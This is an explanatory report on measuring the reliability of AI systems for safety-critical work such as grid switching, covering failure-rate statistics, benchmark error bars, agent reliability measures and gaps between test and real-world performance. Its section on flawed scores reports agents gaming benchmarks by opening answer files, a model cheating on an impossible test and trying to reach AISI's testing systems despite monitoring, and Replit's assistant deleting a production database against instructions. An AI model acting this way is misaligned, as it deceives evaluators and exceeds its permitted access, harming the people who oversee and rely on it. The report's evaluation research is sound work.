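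Covering the whole envelope is hard. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the envelope has no safety gaps and suggests dividing it into small cells to check for them. If the grid company described its network with only ten variables and split each into five ranges, it would have about 9.8 million cells, and its benchmark of 500 situations could reach at most 500 of them.

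The industry's technical standard for machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it was still a draft in October, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers had to decide early how much risk the public should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the answer to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and commercial reactors. Starr compared the risks of nuclear power with those of ordinary life and proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Plant designers could then work back from that limit to how reliable each pump and valve had to be.

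Nuclear regulators have begun to fit AI into this approach. In September 2024, the regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Under these principles, the evidence needed would depend on the consequences of the AI's failure and its degree of autonomy, so a tool that sorts maintenance reports would need far less evidence than one that adjusts a reactor. The paper also discusses how the design of the surrounding system can contain an AI component's failures. The principles are not binding and do not set a failure rate for AI.

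### What formal verification can prove

A test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within stated limits. It used to be too expensive for most software. Even seL4, a small operating system kernel, took engineers about 20 person-years to verify.

AI models can now write some of these proofs, which is bringing the cost down. But every proof has limits. For example, a proof might show that a program won't crash from memory errors, but only for inputs below a certain size.

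A separate program can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote it. People still have to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is the property they need.

The grid company could ask its vendor for a proof that the interlock software never sends a close command for a line with an open work permit. Such a proof would be useful, and a vendor may soon be able to supply it cheaply, but it would not show that the permit records are correct or that the assistant's advice is good.

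Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks themselves. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. One is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proofs were feasible because the networks were small, their inputs were only a handful of numbers, such as distance and speed, and engineers could state precisely what a wrong answer was.

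Judgement is different because nobody has a formula for good switching advice. The company can define an overloaded line, but it can't define in advance when to accept a small overload for five minutes to keep a hospital supplied. A complete definition would amount to a program that gives the advice, so the company would no longer need the assistant's judgement.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on weakened thresholds

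Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, think AI evaluation is eroding this tradition. In Starr's account, engineers measure a risk and society decides through its institutions how much of it to accept. No such process has set limits for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the companies that build the models use their own evaluations instead, and so in effect decide how many deaths are acceptable.

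They find that the term "safety case" has shifted in meaning. In safety engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit someone else has already set. Google DeepMind's framework for advanced models instead uses a safety case to help set the limit. The grid company would be doing something similar if it found that 1.6 dangerous actions a year got through and then declared two a year acceptable.

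They also object to general benchmarks, arguing that a model's score on puzzles is useless as evidence that a command system built on it is safe. They draw a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and no certificate exists for vehicles in general. They expect low military standards to spread to civilian infrastructure, because each sector borrows standards from the other.

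The argument about who sets the limit, and when, is strong, but the evidence that AI evaluations have led to looser limits is weaker. Their main examples of systems in use are Israeli targeting tools in Gaza, which they say the army fielded despite knowing they were inaccurate. That shows an army going ahead without adequate testing, but not that AI companies' evaluations were the reason. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum has since supported their fear more directly by listing test and evaluation among the "blockers" that a Pentagon board may waive.

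Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. This is a fair warning for the grid company, which compared 124 harmful actions with 200. If one of the 124 blacks out a whole region and none of the 200 would have, the lower count does not mean greater safety. But a company that ignores the comparison altogether may reject a tool that would have saved lives.

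They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on limits, and they accept that this could take years or decades. Companies are buying AI now, so the grid company will have to choose a limit itself or ask its regulator for one.

### Why hazard analysis still needs measured failure rates

Other engineers reply that none of these methods works without measurement. The checker calculation used three rates: how often the assistant is dangerous, how often the checker misses, and how large their shared blind spot is. The company knew from hazard analysis to look for all three, but the analysis didn't provide their values.

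A wrong guess changes the design. If the company assumes that 1 recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous when the true figure is 1 in 1,000, it will calculate that its protection must reduce the risk by a factor of about 146 instead of 1,460. It will then install SIL 2 protection where it needs SIL 3.

Pan and colleagues write that frameworks can guide the work, but a claim about reliability needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. Incident reports can't replace those measurements. Ten reported failures might come from a thousand recommendations or from a million, so the company can't calculate a failure rate unless it also counts the recommendations.

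This reply is largely consistent with the view of Khlaaf and Myers West, who want more testing of complete systems for particular uses. They object to tests that have no connection to a hazard or a limit.

Safety engineering also makes the risk easier to measure. Showing directly that only 1 recommendation in 100,000 is dangerous would take an enormous number of tests. With a checker, the company can use far fewer tests to show that the assistant makes a dangerous recommendation 1 time in 1,000 and that the checker misses 1 dangerous recommendation in 100. It also has to show that the two fail independently. Engineers can test this by feeding false breaker positions to both programs in the simulator and counting how often a dangerous recommendation gets past the checker.

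## How much testing a reliability claim requires

Suppose the vendor of the grid assistant claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its recommendations are dangerous. The checker calculation assumed 1 in 1,000, so if the vendor is right, the company needs only a tenth as much protection. The company can test the claim by checking recommendations and counting the dangerous ones. The number it has to check depends mostly on how low a rate it wants to show.

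### Failure-free trials

Call each checked recommendation a trial. If every recommendation has the same chance *p* of being dangerous, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials in a row are all safe is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as *n* grows, so a long clean record counts against high values of *p*. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

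(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. This means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the vendor's claim is true, which also depends on what the company knew before the test.

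| Claim: fewer dangerous than | Clean trials in a row | Time at 40 a day | Time if only storm days count (400 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About a week | 9 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 days | 7 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2 years | 75 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 21 years | 750 years |

Confirming the vendor's claim would therefore take about two years of operation without a failure. Most of the recommendations in that period would fall on ordinary days, so the result would be weak evidence of reliability during storms. Confirming the same rate for storms alone would take 75 years, so in practice any such claim has to be based on simulated storms.

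If one dangerous recommendation turns up, the company needs about 47,400 trials in all, or three and a quarter years of testing. It has to decide before it starts whether to allow one failure. If it plans for 29,956 trials without a failure, sees one and then extends the test to 47,400, a system that makes dangerous recommendations at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has two chances to pass, and will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

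A system that is more reliable than claimed can also fail the test. If the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74%, or 92% on the longer test that allows one failure. To be fairly sure of passing, a vendor needs a product about ten times better than the claim.

### What a score of 97% establishes

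The assistant answered 485 of the 500 questions in the company's benchmark correctly. Another 500 similar questions would probably give a slightly different score. The 95% interval for the underlying accuracy runs from about 95.1% to 98.2%, so the assistant might make from about 270 to 710 errors a year, compared with the 438 assumed in earlier calculations.

Those figures come from the Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend for small benchmarks in *Position*. Evaluators more often use the textbook formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on simulated benchmarks of 100 questions, this formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

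The textbook formula does not work when a test records no failures. If none of the assistant's 15 wrong answers was dangerous, the formula gives a dangerous-error rate of zero, plus or minus zero, even though the company has not proved the assistant harmless. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6%, or about 87 dangerous recommendations a year.

An interval also matters when a score is close to a threshold. *HiBayES* (2025) uses the example of a model that scores 82% when deployment requires 80%. On 500 questions, the interval would run from 78.4% to 85.1%, so the model might not meet the requirement. Yet Keller and colleagues note that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars. For the same score, the interval would be wider on the 125 questions that the grid company withheld from its vendor. If the assistant got 121 of those right, the interval would run from 92.1% to 98.7%.

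### Similar questions and repeated answers

These calculations treat every question as independent. Test writers rarely have 500 separate ideas, so they may write 50 situations and make ten versions of each by changing the load or the name of a line. An assistant that gets one version wrong will probably get several wrong.

Suppose the correlation within each family of ten is 0.3. If the assistant gets one version wrong, its chance of getting another version wrong rises from 3% to about 32%. For families of *m* items with correlation ρ, the number of independent items that would carry the same information is

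n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 135.

The interval for 97% widens to between 92.6% and 98.8%, or about 170 to 1,080 errors a year. Writing more versions of each situation would hardly help. With 100 versions of each, the company would have 5,000 questions, but they would give only as much information as about 163 independent ones, and no number of versions could raise that above 167. Writing new situations would help much more.

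When the assistant answers the same question several times, its answers are not independent, because they share the question's difficulty. Repetition shows how much the answers vary, but an evaluator who counts ten answers to each of 50 questions as 500 independent results will understate the error. The software library *evalci* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole groups of related answers when it estimates uncertainty. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes another correction for language models, clustered standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that even these give confidence intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group of related questions its own accuracy.

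Recommendations in live service also come in families, because the 40 made in a day concern the same network in the same kind of weather. If recommendations from the same day had a correlation of only 0.05, then by the same formula the vendor's claim would take roughly six years to confirm instead of two.

### NIST's case for stating a statistical model

These corrections depend on what the evaluator wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published as AI 800-3, argue that evaluators should choose a statistical model openly and disclose its assumptions. As NIST's *New Report* explains in announcing the publication, a single accuracy figure can answer either of two questions:

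- **Benchmark accuracy:** how well does the model do on these particular questions?
- **Generalized accuracy:** how well would it do on the wider population of questions that these represent?

If the grid assistant always gave the same answer to the same question, one run would measure its benchmark accuracy exactly, at 97%. The interval from 95.1% to 98.2% is for its generalized accuracy. The company cares about generalized accuracy because next winter's situations will not be on the benchmark. Two products might differ clearly on the 500 questions while the company still could not tell which would do better on new ones, and NIST found pairs of language models for which this was the case.

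AI 800-3 demonstrates an approach called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that

ln(chance right / chance wrong) = the system's ability − the question's difficulty,

and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. NIST's team applied mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy came out close to the simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

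The method also shows whether a mediocre score comes from hard questions or from inconsistent answers to the same question. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables of penguin data and a set about logical fallacies. Some penguin questions were much harder than others, but the models answered each one more consistently across repeated tries than they did the fallacy questions.

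The grid company would want to know which pattern its assistant follows. If the assistant always fails on the same 15 situations, engineers can look for what those situations have in common and exclude others like them from the operating envelope. If it fails 3% of the time on every situation, engineers have no particular situations to exclude, although comparing several answers to the same question might catch some errors.

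A mixed model is less helpful for dangerous errors if the tests have found none. With no failures to fit, its estimate would depend mostly on what the evaluator assumed about the population.

### The limit on very low failure rates

Some safety requirements are far stricter than the vendor's 1 in 10,000. The best known, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

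When the test is measured in hours instead of trials, the 3/n rule requires three billion failure-free hours. A single unit running continuously would take about 340,000 years to accumulate them. Ten thousand units would take 34 years, provided the software did not change during that time.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked through a stricter case, in which the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. To meet that target, one unit would have to run for 1,141,550 years, on average, before it failed. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because experiments had shown that such programs fail together too often.

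Littlewood and Strigini put the difficulty another way. If someone knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing, they calculate that the chance of its running for a further time *t* is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for two years without failure, the chance that it will run for two more without failure is 50%. By the same reasoning, to claim a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must already have seen the system run for a billion hours without failure.

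This limit is why the aviation software standard, DO-178, gives no failure rate for software. A 1980s version says that the methods available then did not give results that anyone could trust enough. Littlewood and Strigini, who quote this version, objected that the industry still required a very low failure rate but certified aircraft by other means that could not demonstrate it.

The limit applies to AI well before a billion hours. The grid company will tolerate one dangerous action per century, which is 1 in 1.46 million recommendations. To show that the assistant met this target without a checker or an interlock, the company would need 4.4 million trials with no dangerous action, equivalent to 300 years of service.

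In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at a British defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, following a standard alone may cause them to miss chances to reduce the risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that supporters often credit them with a universal limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They deny setting one, and write that the feasible claim depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

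### Evidence from earlier products

The 3/n rule leaves out anything the company knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and revise it as results arrive. With few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and a carelessly chosen one can lead to what *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calls "dangerously unsound reasoning".

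Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that an assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief.

Suppose the company is 80% confident before testing that the assistant's dangerous rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior puts that 80% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is hardest to detect. The company then needs about 17,300 clean trials, instead of 29,956, to reach 95% confidence in the vendor's claim. It needs only 8,300 if it starts with 90% confidence, but 32,700 if it starts with 50%, which is more than the 3/n rule requires.

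So a prior of 80% would save the company about ten months of testing, but the company has to justify the 80%. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a developer's last *n* products all met their target, and nothing else is known about its success rate, the next product has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. Three successes would give 80%. But the company would have to know that the three earlier products had dangerous rates below 1 in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 clean trials for each product. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and no accepted measure of similarity exists for software.

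### Stress tests, simulation and better-aimed trials

Engineers shorten tests of physical equipment by making conditions harsher. They know how heat ages the insulation in a transformer, so a month at high temperature can stand in for years of normal use. Pan and colleagues describe equivalents for AI: running more tasks per hour, feeding in corrupted or hostile data, and imposing bad weather or faulty tools.

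The first of these collects trials faster. The other two find weaknesses, but converting their results into a failure rate requires a known relationship between stress and failure. The grid assistant may err more often when alarms flood the control room, but no law converts that error rate into the rate for a quiet day. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress tests of software mainly as a debugging aid.

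Simulation saves the most time for a slow system like the grid assistant, which makes only 40 recommendations a day. Butler and Finelli saw little hope of speeding up tests of a flight-control computer, which takes in data ten times a second or more and can't run much faster than real time. They conceded that testers could demonstrate very low failure rates for a slow system that they could test quickly. If the simulator took ten seconds for each recommendation, it could run 29,956 trials in three and a half days. A hundred copies running in parallel could complete the 4.4 million trials for the once-a-century target in about five days.

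Someone still has to judge whether each recommendation was dangerous. An engineer who spent five minutes on each would need about 2,500 hours for all 29,956, so the company would probably use a program. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computers had made long tests feasible, and that the new limit was doubt about whether the test software and the judge of right answers were trustworthy. If the grading program can't recognise one type of dangerous recommendation, a million clean trials provide no evidence about that type. Separately, the simulated situations have to resemble real ones.

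Importance sampling runs more trials in conditions where failures are more likely, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Storm situations make up 2.7% of the assistant's year. If the company made them half of its test, each storm failure would count as about an eighteenth of a failure in the final estimate, and each ordinary-day failure as nearly two.

Testing only in storms could require far fewer trials. If the assistant were dangerous only in storms, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would correspond to 1 in 274 storm recommendations, and 820 storm trials without a failure would be enough to confirm the vendor's claim. But those trials would not detect failures on ordinary days, so the company would have to be right that ordinary days are safe. In NIST's results, the difficulty labels that question writers gave to one benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult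 the questions were for the models. Engineers may be no better at predicting where a switching assistant will fail.

In a sequential test, the company looks at the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough. Suppose it wants to distinguish a system that makes a dangerous recommendation in 1 in 100,000 trials from one that does so in 1 in 10,000, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. Under the standard rule, two dangerous recommendations in the first 18,000 trials are enough to reject the system, but accepting it takes about 32,700 clean trials. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the company would usually reject the system after about 2,000 trials, or 50 days. Sequential testing therefore mainly saves time on bad systems. The company also has to fix the stopping rule beforehand. If it restarted the 29,956-trial test after each failure, a system with a rate of exactly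 1 in 10,000 would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

### Reliability growth

Vendors usually fix a fault when a test exposes it, then continue testing. A reliability growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is, so the vendor doesn't have to restart testing from zero after each fix.

Littlewood and Strigini applied a reliability growth model to failure data from a military-style command and control program. After 6,380 units of testing time and 40 failures, the program's estimated mean time to failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but total testing time had reached 74,364. The ratio of testing time to estimated mean time to failure had therefore risen from 22 to about 70. Further testing improves reliability more slowly because the faults that cause the most failures tend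 to appear first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Growth models also assume that fixes work, and most ignore the possibility that a fix adds a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. This matters more for AI because retraining a model can change its answers to questions unrelated to the fault, whereas a programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often see what else depends on it.

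Pan and colleagues still think growth models are useful if engineers treat each retraining or policy change as a repair and record how much the system is used before and after it. They tried a simple version on self-driving cars in California, using 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when a car left autonomous mode. Failures per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, while Zoox showed no improvement.

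Waymo's failure rate appeared to fall by 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the failures varied more from month to month than independent events would. When Pan and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error rose to 1.6 points and they could no longer distinguish the improvement from zero. They concluded that monitoring should continue. The failure rate also misses dangerous driving that nobody interrupted.

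### What survives an update

A record of safe recommendations is evidence only about the version of the model that made them. If the vendor replaces the assistant's model every three months, each version makes about 3,650 recommendations in service. Even if all of them are safe, they show only that the rate of dangerous recommendations is below about 1 in 1,200. With replacements that frequent, live service alone could never confirm a rate below 1 in 10,000.

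According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), the system under assessment includes the model as well as its standing instructions, the settings that control how it generates text, the documents it searches, its filters, and the rules that send each request to a particular model. A vendor could change any of these other parts without announcing a new version. The company's contract should therefore require notice of each change, and its reliability claim should list the changes that call for new tests.

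Some evidence remains valid after a system is updated. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Bate, 2014) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the versions of everything that went into it, so that software can search the labels after an update and list what is out of date. For the grid company, a new model would invalidate the measured error rate but not the tests of the interlock, whose rule stays the same. The evidence for the checker would be only partly valid, because its code is unchanged but the new model may make different mistakes, and the checker may miss more of them.

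*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) cautions that results from an old version are often a poor prior for the new one, because uncertainty about the effect of the change can outweigh everything learned about the old system. It recommends estimating that effect itself. The grid company could do this by replaying last year's 14,600 situations through both models. If the models gave the same advice in 14,300, engineers would need to examine only the other 300. This would reveal many new faults with little work, but only in situations like last year's.

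A change of conditions is easier to handle than a change of model, since the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car with a clean record in winter that now has to drive in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult situations make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. They calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones.

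Winter driving is therefore a poor substitute for summer driving, and beyond a certain point more of it adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is whether summer really is safer. The method could let the grid company apply some evidence from storms to fine weather, but the company needs to do the reverse, and it has no grounds for believing that storms are no more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

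If the company can't wait for all the evidence, it can extend the system's deployment in stages as its record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage is short enough that, on the evidence so far, the system has a good chance of finishing it without a failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assistant that has run for a month without a failure has about an 81% chance of lasting another week without one, but only an 8% chance of lasting another year. The company might approve the week, then recalculate, and start over when the vendor installs a new model.

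## Whether test results predict performance in use

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble the work the assistant will do in service. If they don't, 30,000 trials without a failure are precise evidence about its performance on different work. A single score also doesn't show the pattern of failures, which often determines whether the company can do anything about them.

### Two assistants that both score 90%

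Suppose the grid company tests two assistants on 100 switching tasks and each gets 90 right. It then runs every task four more times. Assistant A fails the same ten tasks every time. Assistant B fails a different ten or so in each run, because it has a 10% chance of failing each task.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in one run | 90% | About 90% |
| Tasks failed at least once in five runs | 10 | About 41 |
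| Error rate if operators take over every task that failed | 0% | Still 10% |
| Error rate after a majority vote of three answers | 10% | About 3% |

If all ten of A's failures involve restoring a line while a neighbouring line is out for repair, the company can exclude that job and the vendor knows what to work on. B's failures have nothing in common. If the company excluded the 41 tasks that B failed at least once, B would still fail a tenth of the time on the other 59.

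Taking the majority of three answers also reduces B's error rate, to 2.8% if its errors are independent, but doesn't help A. This only works when the system gives advice, because an agent that acts on its first answer will have opened the breaker before the vote.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that an agent which fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

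### Twelve measures of reliability

The first version of the study, released in February 2026, covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models: six from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.2 counted at two settings), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash) and five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.7).

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its tasks.

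The agents did each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used a language model to assess from the records whether the agent had broken any rules. The ranges below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The best possible score on every measure is 1.

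| Dimension | Measure | What it captures | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result each time | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | Same mix of steps | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of action | Same steps in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
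| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Higher confidence on tasks it gets right | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Both of these together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

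If an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

This measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Assistant A would score 1, and Assistant B would score 0.64 over many runs. Each robustness measure is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

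The researchers average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because averaging it in could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, they found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than earlier models but no more reliable on GAIA. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models that the tracker does not cover, so the gap may have narrowed.

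Reliability lags behind accuracy, though by less than the raw scores make it appear. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. But an agent that nearly always fails can still be consistent and robust, so reliability started high and had less room to rise. In terms of distance from a perfect score, the best agent has about a quarter of the worst one's inaccuracy and about two fifths of its unreliability.

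The individual measures are more useful to a buyer than the average. The most accurate agent, at 80%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54, so a grid company could not use its confidence to decide which recommendations a second operator should check. The least accurate agent, at 17%, had higher outcome consistency than ten other agents because it failed the same tasks every time. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task.

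The researchers also corrected their formula for outcome consistency, which had given a score of 0 to any task on which the five runs disagreed. A task that an agent passed four times in five now scores 0.36. *New Paper*, a summary that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote before the correction, gave a range of 30–75% for this measure. The corrected range is much higher.

That summary also gives reasons why the authors might be wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running any experiments. Reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. At those levels, the grid assistant would make one error every 25 days and one every seven years, respectively. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would be perfect within three years, but the authors doubt that it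 will because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

None of the twelve scores is a failure rate as ISO defines it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as a failure, or under what conditions, for general-purpose agents, which may encounter any web page or instruction. A grid company can settle this more easily because it can specify its own tasks and conditions.

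The study also does not show that agents with higher scores fail less often in service. The researchers matched their measures to known failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database in July 2025 despite instructions not to. They concluded in hindsight, without testing the assistant, that the measures could have given warning.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

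A simple way to check the validity of a software test is to ask whether the people who maintain a program would accept the AI's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this in 2026 with code that had passed a popular benchmark's automated tests, and found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* describes a benchmark with a similar standard, in which evaluators ask whether a client would pay for the result. In mid-2026 the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 4.17% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but the grid company faces the same gap between plausible and usable work, since a clear and well-argued switching plan can still name the wrong breaker.

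A score can also be too high because the model has seen the questions during training. Researchers at Scale AI tested for this in 2024 by writing new school maths problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a benchmark that had been public for years. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Because the gap varies between models, a buyer needs to check for inflation in each case and cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

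Agents with internet access can find the answers during the test. When the Princeton researchers audited their own software, they found that the correct answers to GAIA questions were in a file the agent could open. Some file paths revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and in many cases it went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers have since closed all three routes.

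The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more extreme case, in which it accidentally gave a model a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

Faulty answer keys usually lower scores. Of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton researchers used only the other 26. An agent that did everything correctly could have scored as low as 52% on the full set. The errors also made agents look overconfident, because correct answers they were sure of were marked wrong.

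Errors in the answer key matter more as scores approach 100%. If the grid company's key is wrong on 2% of its 500 questions, ten of the assistant's 15 apparent errors could be mistakes in the key. Key errors are more dangerous when they hide the assistant's mistakes. If the vendor's engineers wrote both the key and the training examples, the assistant may have learned their mistakes, and the benchmark will mark them as correct.

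### Changed conditions

A well-known example of a model performing worse in use than its reported results comes from hospitals. Epic, a large US supplier of medical records software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that if one patient developed sepsis and another did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the first 76–83% of the time. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it did so only 63% of the time. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

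Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the original version ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when it used data from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when it used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection. Much of its apparent accuracy came from records that already reflected the doctors' suspicions.

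A grid benchmark built from old control-room records could overstate how well an AI assistant predicts faults. If the records include readings from after the operators started responding to a fault, the assistant may appear to predict a problem that the operators had already noticed.

Conditions can also become more extreme. AI weather models often beat conventional forecasts on average. But Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, several leading AI models did worse than the main European physics-based model and tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. A grid operator that chose its forecasting model by average accuracy could get the worse forecast in a cold spell like the one in Texas in February 2021.

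### What operators do with the advice

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford compared how well language models identify medical conditions alone and when members of the public use them. Given written descriptions of medical problems, the models alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When about 1,300 members of the public worked through the same problems with the same models, they identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group without the models. Some left out important details, and others did not act on good suggestions. Testing the models alone, including on exam-style benchmarks, did not predict this result, and neither did tests with simulated patients. The models date from 2024, and trained operators should do better than members of the public.

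Experts can also follow bad advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right answer 82% of the time when the rating was correct, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were right in 20% of cases with a wrong rating. Someone who assumed that the most experienced radiologists would overrule 82% of wrong ratings would have expected errors in 18% of those cases, about a third of the actual 55%.

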